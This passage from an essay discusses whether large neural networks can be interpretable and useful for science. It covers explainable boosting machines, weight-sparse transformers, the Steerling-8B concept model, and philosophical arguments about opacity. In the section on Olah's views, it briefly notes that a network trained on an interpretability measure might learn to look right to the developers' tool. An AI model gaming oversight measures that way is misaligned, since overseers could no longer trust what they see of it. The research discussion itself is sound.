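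β₀ is a constant. Each fᵢ is a curve that the model learns for one input, and each fᵢⱼ is a surface that it learns for a pair of inputs. A physicist can plot them all and see how they affect the result. A deeper dip in the top half strongly favoured the partial type, which makes sense because the researchers had flipped the images so that partial solitons were always at the top. The dip's position in the bottom half made almost no difference, as they expected, since a soliton can appear anywhere in the cloud.

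The study compared this model with convolutional networks, which learn their own features in the form of small filters that slide across an image. It measured balanced accuracy, which is the share of each type that a model recognises, averaged across all types.

| Model | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Simple convolutional network, average of 10 runs | 78.3% |
| Convolutional network designed for solitons, best run | 87.0% |
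| Explainable boosting machine | 92.2% |
| The same, with extra vortex images made by symmetry | 94.3% |

Spielman and Zwolak conclude that an interpretable model can be more accurate than a complex one, but the comparison favoured their model in two ways. They hadn't tuned the networks' settings. More importantly, the correct labels came from an earlier classifier that used numbers from Mexican-hat fits. The interpretable model therefore received the same kind of information that had determined the labels, while the networks had to extract it from pixels. The test set for the networks also contained only 27 vortices, so classifying one more or one fewer correctly would change balanced accuracy by 1.2 points.

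Spielman and Zwolak expect the networks would improve with much more data, but the result is still useful to a laboratory that already knows which quantities matter and has few labelled images. Small models have done well in other sciences too, as very small recurrent networks have in cognitive science.

Spielman and Zwolak also compared methods for removing stray patterns of light from images of atoms. The standard method estimates the unwanted light as a weighted sum of template images. They built a more complex neural network, but it reduced the error only slightly, and they had to test more than 100 combinations of settings for it. A version of the standard method with 75 templates has about 12 million parameters, but a physicist can look at each template and often recognise a pattern such as a diffraction ring. A model with millions of parameters can therefore be easy to interpret if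 those parameters form a small number of recognisable parts.

### Images and language

In *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, Rudin and Carlson (2019) claim that most methods perform similarly on data whose variables already mean something, such as age or blood pressure. For raw pixels or sound recordings, they recommend neural networks.

Logistic regression can tell a handwritten 0 from a 1 by giving each pixel a weight. Pixels in the middle count towards 1, and pixels on the left and right count towards 0. A reader can understand the model from a picture of its weights. But if someone writes the digit slightly to one side, its ink falls on pixels with different weights, and the model may get it wrong. A convolutional network detects the same shapes all over the image, so a small shift matters much less. Photographs also vary in lighting, angle and background, and nobody has found a small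 set of readable rules that recognises their contents nearly as well as a large network does.

Rudin and colleagues' theory can account for this. They say that the Rashomon set can be very small when a complicated function determines the labels without noise, and recognising objects in clear photographs is probably close to that. Their packing argument also requires a simple model near every complex one. Short decision trees can often approximate longer ones, but no known class of small, readable models can approximate a good image classifier.

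Noise alone doesn't make simple models competitive, and language is a counterexample. The next word in a text is often impossible to predict with certainty, and the scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted includes a term for the error that even a perfect model would make. Yet larger models keep reducing the rest of the error. A table of how often each word follows the two before it is easy to read, but it can't use a fact from the previous page. No small readable model answers questions or writes code nearly as well as today's large language models.

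For images, Rudin's colleagues changed the network by adding a layer that compares parts of a new photograph with parts of training photographs. The network might identify a clay-coloured sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of sparrows in the training set. The final score is a weighted sum of these similarities, so the comparisons are part of the calculation rather than an explanation added afterward. Rudin reports that such networks are about as accurate as the ones they are based on. But a deep network still calculates the similarities, and a user who sees that two throats match may not know what the network treated as similar. The method makes a large model easier to interpret, but it doesn't show that a small one would predict as well.

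### Why a short equation can still be hard to understand

Even when a simple model predicts well, scientists may learn little about the world from it. In the FICO comparison, Rudin and colleagues scrambled one variable at a time to see how much each model depended on it. Scrambling a measure of how much of their available credit borrowers were using raised logistic regression's error by 23 percent but did not change the additive model's. Scrambling the number of recent credit inquiries raised the additive model's error by 8 percent and logistic regression's by only 2 percent. Someone who studied only one of these models could be misled about which variables matter. Rudin and colleagues recommend measuring a variable's importance across the whole Rashomon set, which would show whether every good model depends on it.

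Rowan and Doostan argue that even a very short equation may not be interpretable in the sense that matters to scientists. They imagine an algorithm that finds this relationship between the force F on the end of a beam and the distance u that the end moves:

u = λ₁F − λ₂F²

An engineer would recognise the first term as ordinary elastic bending and the second as the beam stiffening as it bends further. The engineer would also know not to trust the equation for forces above λ₁/(2λ₂), where it predicts that pushing harder moves the beam less. Both judgments depend on already knowing about beams. If F were instead the number of hours a student spends revising and u the student's test score relative to the average, the equation would be just as short, but it would no longer be clear what the terms mean or when the equation stops applying.

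They also imagine an algorithm that finds an equation for the concentration c of a substance in a moving fluid:

∂c/∂t + λ₁ ∂c/∂x − λ₂ ∂²c/∂x² − λ₃c + λ₄ |∂c/∂x| c = 0

The first term is the change in concentration over time. The next three represent the flow carrying the substance along, the substance spreading out, and a chemical reaction. The last term is short too, but it doesn't correspond to any familiar process. Even if the equation predicted new data correctly, scientists wouldn't know why that term was there. By contrast, engineers can interpret a long, complicated formula for the energy stored in a stretched material because they know what it represents.

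Rowan and Doostan consider a learned model interpretable only if scientists can derive it from basic physical principles, or if it is a measured component of a model they can derive. This is stricter than Rudin's approach, which lets the meaning of interpretability depend on the application. Three readable rules may be enough for a judge or a loan applicant, who mainly needs to know how a model reached its decision, but not for a physicist who wants to know why the world behaves as it does.

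Rowan and Doostan still think scientists have a reason to prefer short equations, because someone may be able to derive them later. Kepler found simple laws of planetary motion without knowing why they held, and about 70 years later Newton derived them from mechanics and gravity. A neural network might have predicted the planets' positions just as well, but it is hard to see how Newton could have derived its millions of weights.

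## The case that interpretability can be trained into large models

Developers normally train a network only to predict accurately, so nothing rewards it for arranging its features in a way people can follow. Some researchers therefore blame opacity on how networks are trained rather than on their size. Barez and colleagues warn that the gap between what models can do and what people know about how they do it may widen as models grow. If training is the main cause, developers could narrow that gap without giving up large models, which matters most for images and language, where small readable models can't compete.

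### Olah's curve

Chris Olah, who led an interpretability team at OpenAI in 2019, expected stronger models to become easier to interpret, at least for a while. In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Evan Hubinger (2019) described interpretability as falling, rising and then falling again as models get stronger. The simplest models, such as linear regression, are easy to interpret because a reader can look at their coefficients. Somewhat stronger models are harder because they lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need and rely on muddled substitutes. Still stronger models can represent the proper concepts, which makes them easier to interpret. Olah expected this to continue until models reached roughly human performance, after which their concepts would still be precise but increasingly unfamiliar to people. Commenting under the post, Olah called it a pretty accurate description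 and added that people might still learn the unfamiliar concepts, with more and more effort.

The curve is about how strong a model is, which isn't the same as its number of layers or parameters. Olah used InceptionV1 as an example, having found this image classifier more interpretable than AlexNet. InceptionV1 is more accurate and has 22 layers to AlexNet's eight, but only about a tenth as many parameters. The example suggests that extra depth needn't make a network harder to interpret, but it can't show that extra parameters help.

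The evidence was also thin. Daniel Filan, who reviewed the post about a year later, accepted that stronger classifiers seemed to use concepts closer to human ones. But researchers mostly couldn't explain how the networks constructed those concepts. When they searched widely for the image that most strongly activated a neuron, they often got a bizarre, unrecognizable picture. Filan compared the problem to one in neuroscience, where researchers struggle to recover concepts from a brain's wiring even though people understand their own concepts easily.

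Two later projects have tested part of the curve, one with weight-sparse transformers and one with the language model Steerling-8B. Both found that some measures of interpretability improved as models grew. However, both projects changed the training to make their networks more interpretable, so the results don't show that ordinary networks follow the curve. Their models were also too weak to test the predicted fall in interpretability beyond human performance.

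Olah had also suggested changing the training to reward a network for how it reached an answer as well as for the answer itself, much as teachers ask pupils to show their work. Olah and several coauthors recognised the danger that a network might learn to look right to whatever tool the developers were using. A measure that a network was trained to improve is therefore weaker evidence than a test it has never encountered.

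### Forcing most weights to zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of their weights to be zero. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each weight matrix and set the others to zero. They began with all the weights and gradually kept fewer, down to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Training still calculated an adjustment for every weight, so a weight that had been set to zero could return if its adjustment was large enough.

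Each neuron was limited to a few connections to discourage superposition. This limit makes it harder for the network to spread a feature over many neurons or to use one neuron for many unrelated functions.

To see whether this worked, the team wrote 20 tasks in which a model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of code. In one, it must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The team looked for the smallest circuit that could do each task. They attached a switch to every node, meaning a neuron or a channel through which part of the network reads or writes information. They trained the switches to turn off as many nodes as possible while keeping the task loss at 0.15, which means giving the right answer a probability of roughly 86 percent. They fixed each switched-off node at its average activation over the training data. They measured the circuit's size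 by counting the connections left.

The team compared a sparse model with a dense one, an ordinary network in which nearly all the weights are nonzero. The two predicted code about equally well overall, but the sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller. When the researchers switched off only the circuit for a task, performance on that task dropped sharply, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

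The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and nine connections. Early in the network, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later in the network, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string, where that second signal determines which mark comes next.

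Another circuit decides whether a Python list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects each opening bracket, averages that signal over all the text so far, and treats a high average as a sign of a nested list. From this, the researchers predicted that the circuit would fail on long lists, since two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 among ten tokens but only 0.02 among 100. The complete model did fail in this way, and so did dense models of similar ability. The researchers also made the sparse model close a simple list with two brackets by putting an unmatched bracket in a comment before the list. These predictions are stronger evidence of understanding than the circuit's size, because they held for inputs that the team hadn't used to find the circuit.

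Gao and colleagues studied only three circuits this closely. They chose ones that looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. The six main channels in the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the team thinks it would be hard to trace the circuit without already knowing the task. In harder tasks, some concepts are still spread over several nodes that also do other things.

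Increasing the number of zeros without changing the model's total size made circuits smaller but predictions worse, which is a real trade-off between interpretability and accuracy. But when the team widened the layers and kept the same number of nonzero weights, both improved. Doubling the width halves the average number of connections per neuron, because the same number of nonzero weights is spread over twice as many neurons. It also quadruples the number of positions in each table of weights, so there are more possible arrangements of the nonzero weights for training to find. A larger network can therefore be easier to read if its extra size consists of width and zeros. The experiment did not test the effect of depth, because the number of layers stayed the same.

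Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. The team also had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, which is about the size of AlexNet. They don't expect weight-sparse models ever to match the best dense ones.

Gao and colleagues suggest two ways around this. One is to build sparse models up to the level of GPT-3 and look for patterns that dense models might share. The other is to train a sparse model alongside a dense one, with small networks that translate activations between them. In an early trial, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar edit in another task had a weaker effect.

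### Explaining one weight at a time

A circuit describes what a group of weights does in one task, but the same weights may do something else in other text. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) therefore tried to explain single weights across all the kinds of text a model had trained on. They set one weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most, then asked a language model to write a short Python function to pick out those places. For one weight, the function selected the words "import" and "from".

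To check a function, they removed the weight everywhere and then restored it only where the function applied. They calculated

recovery = 1 − (loss after restoring − original loss)/(loss without the weight − original loss)

A recovery of 1 means that the weight matters only in the places that the function selected. They also restored the weight everywhere except those places, which should recover almost nothing. They counted a weight as interpretable if recovery was at least 0.75 in the selected places and at most 0.25 in the others, and if the function selected at most half of the text. The weight for "import" and "from" scored 1 in the selected places and 0 in the others.

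In the stricter version of the test, the function also had to work reliably on ten new samples of text.

| Model | Nonzero weights passing on the original text | Passing the stricter test |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse code model from Gao and colleagues | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense model trained on simple stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense general model | 12.0% | 0.4% |

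The fairest comparison is between the two story models because they have the same architecture and training text. The share of interpretable weights was about six times as high in the sparse model as in the dense one. The new samples also mattered, because many functions for dense models had fit chance patterns in the first text, and almost none of them held up on the new samples.

Still, 85 percent of the nonzero weights in the best model failed. Some may have failed because of the method, whose functions could test nearby tokens but couldn't express an idea such as "this phrase refers to a person". The choice of language model also changed the rates by up to about 30 percentage points, although the ranking of the four networks stayed the same.

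A weight that passes is only partly explained, because the function identifies where the weight matters but not what it calculates there. The circuits themselves are also in some doubt. Gao and colleagues accept that holding the rest of a network at its average is an imperfect way to test whether a circuit works as it does in the full model. Drori, who trained the two story models, has warned that circuits in weight-sparse models may be interpretable but unfaithful to what the model does.

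### A language model with named concepts

The AI company Guide Labs has tried to make a much larger model interpretable. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes the model, Steerling-8B, which has about eight billion parameters. It is a diffusion language model, which means it learns by filling in masked tokens. It writes in blocks of 64 tokens and can fill in the tokens within each block in any order.

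Its design comes from concept bottleneck models, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020. Such a model first estimates whether each concept on a list is present, then calculates its answer from those estimates alone. A bird classifier might estimate whether a bird has blue wings and a curved beak, then add up the evidence for each species. A reader can see how much each concept contributed and change one to see how the answer changes. However, someone has to label the concepts in the training data, and no list is likely to contain everything a language model needs.

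Guide Labs automated the labelling. A language model wrote short tags for 44 million passages, producing about 14 million different tags. The team grouped tags with similar meanings, discarded incoherent groups, merged near-duplicates and had the language model name the remaining groups. They then added a small number of labels for qualities such as tone, bringing the total to 33,732. Another network then labelled the whole training corpus.

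They also checked whether the concepts made sense to people. Nine people looked at lists of typical words for 100 concepts. They recognised a concept in 55 percent of their responses and found the words incoherent in 17 percent. People then rated names for 34 of these concepts without knowing who had written them. The language model's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, and names written by other people averaged 3.50. The model's names are therefore about as good as human ones, but the full list may still contain many weak concepts.

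Steerling-8B uses the list in a concept module just before its output. At each position in a text, the transformer produces a list of numbers, h, which the module splits into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

The first part, k, is a weighted sum of directions for the labelled concepts. The second, u, does the same for about 101,000 unlabelled concepts that the model learns by itself. The remainder, ε, is whatever the other two parts leave out. The model's score for a possible token depends linearly on h, so it splits into the same three parts. If the word "goal" had a score of 8, the labelled concept "football" might contribute 3, other labelled concepts 1, unlabelled concepts 3 and the remainder 1. In the finished model, at most 32 labelled and 128 unlabelled concepts contribute at each position.

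The sum is exact because ε is defined as what is left over, so anyone could split the numbers in any network this way, even with completely wrong labels. Only training can give the labels meaning. Guide Labs penalised the model when its labelled concepts disagreed with the labels for a passage. It trained the unlabelled concepts to reproduce what the labelled ones missed, and penalised overlap between the two. It also randomly dropped parts of the remainder during training so that the model would depend on it less. A version with no remainder lost so much capability that Guide Labs kept the remainder.

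### Whether the cost grows with compute

Guide Labs trained smaller models with and without the concept module, over three orders of magnitude of compute. It did this both for its diffusion design and for ordinary transformers that predict the next token. For each type, the team fitted a scaling law to the lowest loss L they could reach with an amount of compute C:

L = a × C^α

The exponent α is negative because more compute lowers the loss. The module changed α from −0.060 to −0.070 for the next-token models and from −0.053 to −0.072 for the diffusion models. Madsen and colleagues call this a small, fixed offset for each type of model and conclude that the performance penalty of interpretability doesn't grow with scale.

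The effect of a fixed change in an exponent grows with compute, though. The relative loss, meaning the loss with the module divided by the loss without it, is proportional to C raised to the difference between the two exponents. If the module had made α higher by 0.010, the relative loss would have grown by 2.3 percent with every tenfold increase in compute, and by about 7 percent over a thousandfold increase. But α was lower with the module. Taken at face value, the exponents imply that the relative loss fell by 2.3 percent per tenfold increase for the next-token models and by 4.3 percent for the diffusion models.

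If these trends continued, models with the module would eventually predict better than models without it. Madsen and colleagues think the fitted exponents are probably too steep. The list of concepts is the same length at every model size, so the module contains about 89 percent of the parameters when the transformer has 10 million, but only about 4 percent in Steerling-8B. This puts the smallest models at a disadvantage that shrinks quickly as models grow, which exaggerates the improvement. The experiments therefore showed no sign that the module harms prediction more in larger models, but they can't show what happens once the disadvantage of small size has disappeared.

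The Steerling-8B results confirm that the simple formula is unreliable. Extended to the compute used for the large model, it predicted a loss of about 2.25, but the actual loss was 2.72. A formula with a separate term for unavoidable error, like the one Hoffmann and colleagues used, came closer, predicting 2.61.

The module also made the best model size grow faster with compute. For each tenfold increase in compute, the best number of parameters for next-token models grew by a factor of about 3.4 without the module and about 4.2 with it.

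| Model | Average on seven benchmarks |
|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 48.2% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3% |
| Steerling-8B | 51.6% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 60.0% |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3% |

The other developers used 2 to 16 times as much compute as Guide Labs, so Steerling-8B did reasonably well for the compute it used. After training to follow instructions, it was further behind the better models, averaging 33.6 percent on six benchmarks, against 55.4 for LLaMA 3 and 54.7 for LLaDA, which is also a diffusion model. These comparisons can't isolate the concept module's effect on performance because the models also differ in their training data and methods. An ordinary model trained on the same data with the same compute would be a better control. The other models in the table all date from early 2025 or before, so the method's effect on a model as strong as today's best is unknown.

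### What the four measures leave unexplained

All four measures of interpretability that Guide Labs tracked improved with compute in both types of model. The team then used the small diffusion models to predict how Steerling-8B would score.

| Measure | What it tests | Predicted | Steerling-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | Whether the model detects the labelled concepts | 0.002 | 0.002 |
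| Independence loss (lower is better) | Whether the labelled and unlabelled parts overlap | 2.157 | 1.550 |
| Concept contribution (higher is better) | How much of a score comes from concepts and not the remainder | 0.915 | 0.876 |
| Concept alignment, from 1 to 5 (higher is better) | Whether the tokens that a concept favours fit its name | 3.870 | 3.770 |

The predictions based on compute were fairly close. But when the team accounted for parameters and data separately, they predicted an independence loss of 0.624, and Steerling-8B did much worse. This second analysis also indicated that extra parameters mainly reduced concept loss and independence loss, while extra data mainly improved alignment. These results fit Olah's expectation that models become clearer as they grow, but three of the measures are close to what Guide Labs had trained the models to improve. Alignment is more informative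 because nothing in the small models' training rewarded it directly.

The concept loss is hard to interpret without a baseline because it is averaged over all 33,732 labels, nearly all of which are absent from any given passage. In a test on 597,000 passages, the labelling network assigned about 8.3 labels per passage. A model that ignored the text and gave every label the same probability, 8.3/33,732, would have a loss of about 0.0023. Steerling-8B's published loss is 0.002, which alone is little evidence that the model recognises the concepts.

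Concept contribution has a more serious limitation, because it counts labelled and unlabelled concepts together:

(|k| + |u|)/(|k| + |u| + |ε|)

Each term here is the absolute value of that part's contribution to a token's score. A model would get 0.88 if labelled concepts supplied 78 percent of the total and unlabelled ones 10 percent. It would also get 0.88 if those percentages were reversed, although a reader could then name the reasons for only a small part of each prediction. Contributions of opposite sign can also inflate the measure. If labelled concepts add 10 to a score, unlabelled ones subtract 9 and the remainder adds 1, the measure is 0.95, even though the remainder accounts for half of the final score of 2.

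A labelled concept may also contain more than its name suggests. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that carries information about gender. Its numerical contribution would be correct, but its name would be misleading. The independence measure can't rule out every such overlap because it detects only linear relationships. For example, a quantity that is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1 has no linear relationship with its square, even though it completely determines the square.

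Guide Labs also tested the concepts by steering, which means adding a concept's direction to the transformer's activations to make the model write about it. After the main training run, about a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the team added them. Yet the model had scored 0.851 for contribution and 3.73 for alignment, almost as high as the finished version, so good scores didn't guarantee that the model could use an added concept. Guide Labs attributes the failure to the model never having encountered such additions in training. It then trained the model to respond to them, and the average score for how strongly the target concept appeared in the text rose from 1.07 to 1.25 out of 2.

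Even if every label were accurate, most of Steerling-8B would remain unexplained, because the module comes after all the transformer's layers. It can identify "medication dosage" as a reason for choosing a word, but it can't show how the layers identified dosage as the topic or whether they mixed up two drugs. Madsen and colleagues don't claim that people can understand the entire model. Gao and colleagues can follow the steps between input and output, but only for simple tasks in small models.

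Equally accurate models can rely on different variables, as the models of loan defaults did. A shared list of concepts helps with this problem. If Steerling-8B were trained twice with the same list, the explanations from both versions would use the same terms, although the importance of each concept could still differ.

The unlabelled concepts may be the most important ones for scientific discovery. Guide Labs built its list of labelled concepts from existing text, so a pattern that nobody had described would probably remain unnamed, either among the unlabelled concepts or in the remainder.

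## The case that an opaque model can still serve discovery

Scientists usually judge a hypothesis by the evidence for it, wherever the idea came from. If they get a hypothesis from a network that nobody can interpret and an experiment confirms it, the confirmation doesn't depend on how the network worked. Some philosophers therefore argue that scientists can learn with large networks even though the networks are opaque. If they are right, the argument against scale fails even if simple models predict less accurately and nobody learns to interpret the large ones.

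### Leads and findings

In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, Duede (2022) relies on a distinction philosophers of science have drawn since at least 1938 between how scientists arrive at an idea (the context of discovery) and their reasons for accepting it (the context of justification).

A doctor who treats a patient because a network diagnosed cancer is using the network's output as a finding. Opacity is a serious problem here because the doctor can't evaluate the reasons for the diagnosis, which are inside the network. A researcher who runs an experiment because a network made a hypothesis look promising is using the output only as a lead, and the experiment has to justify whatever the researcher concludes.

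Duede describes how scientists can use a network to find leads. They suppose two sets of facts are connected, collect data on both, and train a network to predict one from the other. If it predicts well on new examples, there is probably some connection to find. They then study how its predictions behave, propose their own rule for the connection, and test that rule without using the network.

### Knots and aftershocks

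Duede's first case comes from the mathematics of knots, which are closed loops in three-dimensional space. Mathematicians describe a knot by quantities that stay the same when the loop is bent but not cut. Some of these quantities are geometric and others algebraic. Mathematicians suspected that the two kinds were connected but had no precise conjecture. In 2021, Davies and colleagues trained a network to predict an algebraic quantity called the signature from a list of geometric ones. It was right about 78 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by chance.

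The team then measured how sensitive the network's error was to each input. Three inputs stood out: a real number, λ, and the real and imaginary parts of a complex number, μ. The mathematicians combined these into a new quantity, the natural slope, which is the real part of λ/μ. They conjectured that the slope nearly determines the signature, constructed some awkward knots that broke the conjecture, revised it, and proved the new version:

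|2σ(K) − slope(K)| < c × vol(K) × inj(K)⁻³

Here σ(K) is the signature of knot K, vol and inj measure the geometry of the space around the knot, and c is a constant. The proof is valid whether or not the network was accurate.

One objection is that measuring the network's sensitivity was already a way of interpreting it. Duede replies that the team applied the method only to the inputs, which mathematicians already understood. The team could have found the same three inputs by trying different combinations, so the method only saved computation. That seems right, but the team also benefited greatly from having inputs that already had names. A network that predicted signatures from pictures of knots might have been just as accurate without giving the mathematicians any named quantities to combine.

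The second case is about where aftershocks happen. In *Deep learning of aftershock patterns following large earthquakes*, DeVries, Viégas and colleagues (2018) trained a network on records of more than 131,000 earthquakes. According to Scientific American, they divided the area around each main shock into cells 5 kilometres to a side and gave the network the change in stress at the centre of each cell. The network estimated how likely each cell was to have an aftershock.

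Duede reports that a neural network for predicting where aftershocks occur scored 0.85, against 0.583 for the best existing theory. The score is the probability that a model ranks a random cell with an aftershock above a random cell without one, so guessing would score 0.5. Without needing to look inside the network, its developers then compared its predictions with known physical quantities. Three of these, including the maximum change in shear stress, explained nearly all the variation in the predictions, although geophysicists hadn't thought they were relevant. Duede argues that the network's accuracy only gave geophysicists a reason to revise their theory, and that the revised theory has to be judged on its fit with physics and on its own predictions.

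This case is weaker evidence for deep networks than it first seemed. Synced (2019) reported that the data scientist Rajiv Shah had criticised the study's modelling as careless, and that the researchers had questioned Shah's knowledge of earthquakes. *Nature* then published a critique by Mignan and Broccardo (2019), *One neuron versus deep learning in aftershock prediction*, which compared networks of decreasing complexity. According to Tripathy-Lang, all of them gave similar results, and the simplest was a single neuron, which is equivalent to logistic regression. Opacity did no harm here, but the geophysicists apparently didn't need an opaque model to get their lead.

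### Evidence that links a model to the world

Sullivan (2022) goes further than Duede, arguing in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that an opaque model can itself help scientists understand a phenomenon, provided they have enough evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon. She calls a lack of such evidence "link uncertainty".

She starts with the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Two kinds of coin sit on a checkerboard, and a coin moves to the nearest empty square whenever more than 70 percent of its neighbours are of the other kind. The board ends up segregated, even though no coin moves merely because it is in a local minority. This shows how segregation could arise from mild preferences. The model explained segregation in real cities only after researchers tested, years later, whether people's preferences affect where they move, and following the path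 of every coin would have added nothing to that explanation.

Sullivan then compares three neural networks that she considers equally opaque:

| What the network predicts | From what | Evidence for the link |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a mole is cancerous | Photographs of skin | Strong, because doctors already know that a mole's appearance is related to cancer |
| Which diseases a patient will develop | Medical records | Partial, because the model seems to rely in part on doctors' earlier decisions to order tests |
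| Sexual orientation | Photographs from dating sites | Very weak as support for a biological theory, because grooming and photo conventions affect the predictions |

With five photographs of each person, the last network scored 0.91 for men and 0.83 for women on the measure used in the aftershock study. Its developers suggested that it supported a theory about hormones before birth. Sullivan replies that high accuracy can't support that theory if the network may be detecting how people present themselves. She concludes that the three networks are equally opaque but differ in how much they help scientists understand because the outside evidence differs.

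However, scientists may need to examine a model to find out which evidence is relevant. A network that seemed to distinguish wolves from dogs was really detecting snow in the background, and research on wolves would not have revealed that. Sullivan agrees that scientists need to know roughly what a model relies on, and she thinks saliency maps and similar tests can usually show this. Such maps can be unreliable, so this requirement may be harder to meet than she suggests. In a later paper, *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, she argues that when mistakes would be more harmful, scientists need both stronger outside evidence and more transparency.

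### Understanding a model and understanding its subject

The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta has argued that neuroscientists' models can be easy to understand or accurate, but not both. In *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, Crook and Kästner largely accept this about individual models but deny that it implies a trade-off between accuracy and understanding the brain. Someone may learn more about the brain by partly understanding an accurate model than by fully understanding an inaccurate one.

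They imagine a system whose behaviour depends on five factors. Bob's model adds up two of them, and he understands it perfectly. Alice's model includes all five, but she can't keep track of the last one and estimates

0.8x₁ + 0.9x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄

For example, suppose the fifth factor has a weight of 0.1 and every factor equals 10. The true value is 27, while Alice estimates 26 and Bob estimates 20. If the third factor doubles, the true value rises to 34 and Alice's estimate to 33, but Bob's stays at 20. Alice understands more of the system than Bob does, even though she understands less of her model.

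The example is convincing about complexity, but Alice knows which factor in the world each of her variables corresponds to. Most numbers in a neural network have no such labels. Alice's model is hard to understand only because its explanation is complicated, but Crook and Kästner recognise that a model can also be hard to understand because nobody has extracted an explanation from it at all.

For the other problem they rely on interpretability. They propose that neuroscientists train a network on a task that brains perform, check whether it behaves like a brain, work out its internal structure, turn that structure into hypotheses about the brain, and test those with ordinary experiments. They cite work by Olah's group as evidence that a network's internal structure can be worked out. The group found that more than 50,000 parameters in an image classifier detect curves by a method that takes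 only a few sentences to describe.

Neuroscientists can also learn from networks whose inner workings they haven't deciphered. To test whether short-term changes in the strength of synapses, the connections between neurons, help with working memory, Kozachkov and colleagues (2022) trained some networks with such changes and others without them. Both kinds remembered items despite distractions, but those with the changes coped better with losing connections, and their activity was more like that of a primate's prefrontal cortex. The researchers could interpret the comparison because they had chosen how the networks differed.

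### Networks as microscopes

Olah has suggested a more ambitious use for neural networks, which he calls microscope AI. Researchers would train a network to predict a large body of data and then interpret it to find out what it had learned about the world. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* illustrates this with Google Translate. People normally use the program for its translations, but linguists could interpret it to learn what it had picked up about languages in training. Olah was interested in microscope AI partly for safety, since people would take any actions themselves instead of leaving them to an AI agent. But he thought it unlikely that microscopes could compete with agents.

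Networks appeal to scientists because they can find complicated patterns in amounts and kinds of data that other methods can't handle. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that conventional methods typically assume linear relationships and depend on what researchers already expect. It reports that some versions of microscope AI are already possible, depending on what researchers want to learn. But most scientists can't use them, because the work requires expertise in machine learning, interpretability and the scientific subject, and few people have all three.

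Unlike Duede's approach, Microscope AI depends on interpretability. The aftershock team needed only the network's predictions, which they could compare with physical quantities. If they had wanted to know what the network had learned about stress, an unreadable network would not have helped. The knot study falls in between, because the mathematicians learned which inputs mattered but had to work out the relationship themselves.

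Interpreting a network correctly isn't enough to establish a fact about the world. A perfect interpretation of the wolf classifier would reveal a rule about snow rather than a fact about wolves. Researchers who use a network as a microscope therefore also need the outside evidence that Sullivan describes.

### When nobody can check the output

Duede's argument works best in mathematics, where a proof can settle a question. Elsewhere an independent check may be slow, expensive or impossible. Duede doesn't claim that opacity is harmless in those cases, and gives protein folding as an example of scientists using a network's outputs as findings. Scientists could still trust such outputs if they had a way to establish a network's reliability other than understanding its reasoning or testing it on held-out data, but Duede says nobody has developed one.

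AlphaFold's public database contains more than 214 million predicted protein structures, far more than biologists could determine by experiment. They can check a sample, but that mainly shows how often AlphaFold is right about similar proteins. Their general knowledge of how proteins fold also helps them spot implausible predictions. Curtis-Trudel, Roe and Voudouris (2025), in *How deep learning can justify pursuit, and why it matters*, note that AlphaFold sometimes confidently predicts a stable shape for part of a protein that has none. A biologist who plans an experiment around that shape may discover the mistake, but someone who just takes the structure from the database may not.

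The philosopher Florian Boge worries that particle physicists may confirm a result and still lack the concepts to explain it.

### The cost of following leads

Even when scientists can check a lead, doing so takes time and money. Curtis-Trudel and colleagues propose that the case for pursuing a hypothesis H depends on

P(H) = expected scientific value − expected practical cost

Scientists may accept H, reject it or remain undecided. The expected value is the sum of the values of these outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

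Suppose accepting a hypothesis is worth 100, rejecting it is worth 10, remaining undecided is worth 0, and testing it costs 20. An ordinary guess has a 5 percent chance of acceptance and a 75 percent chance of rejection. Its expected value is 12.5, so it isn't worth testing. A network suggests a hypothesis with a 20 percent chance of acceptance and a 60 percent chance of rejection. Its expected value is 26, so scientists should test it even if they have no idea why the network suggested it.

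But they have to know how good the network's suggestions are. If the real chance of acceptance is 10 percent and the chance of rejection is 70 percent, the expected value is only 17 and they lose by following the lead. Duede considers accuracy on held-out data enough to guide such choices. Curtis-Trudel and colleagues think it is often not enough, because a network may rely on a shortcut that works in the test data and fails elsewhere. Interpretability could expose the shortcut before anyone pays for an experiment. Opacity can therefore make discovery more expensive even when it does not affect the justification of the final result.

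Networks can also make hypotheses easier to test, as AlphaFold does by giving biologists a structure to start from. This can make many modest hypotheses worth testing. Curtis-Trudel and colleagues warn that it can also tempt scientists to pursue poor ideas because they are easy to test. They cite a 2025 study by Si and colleagues in which experts carried out research ideas from language models and from other experts, and the models' ideas were less fruitful. Language models have improved since, so the gap may have changed, but the study shows why it is risky to judge ideas by how promising they look.

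### Whether accurate weather models explain the weather

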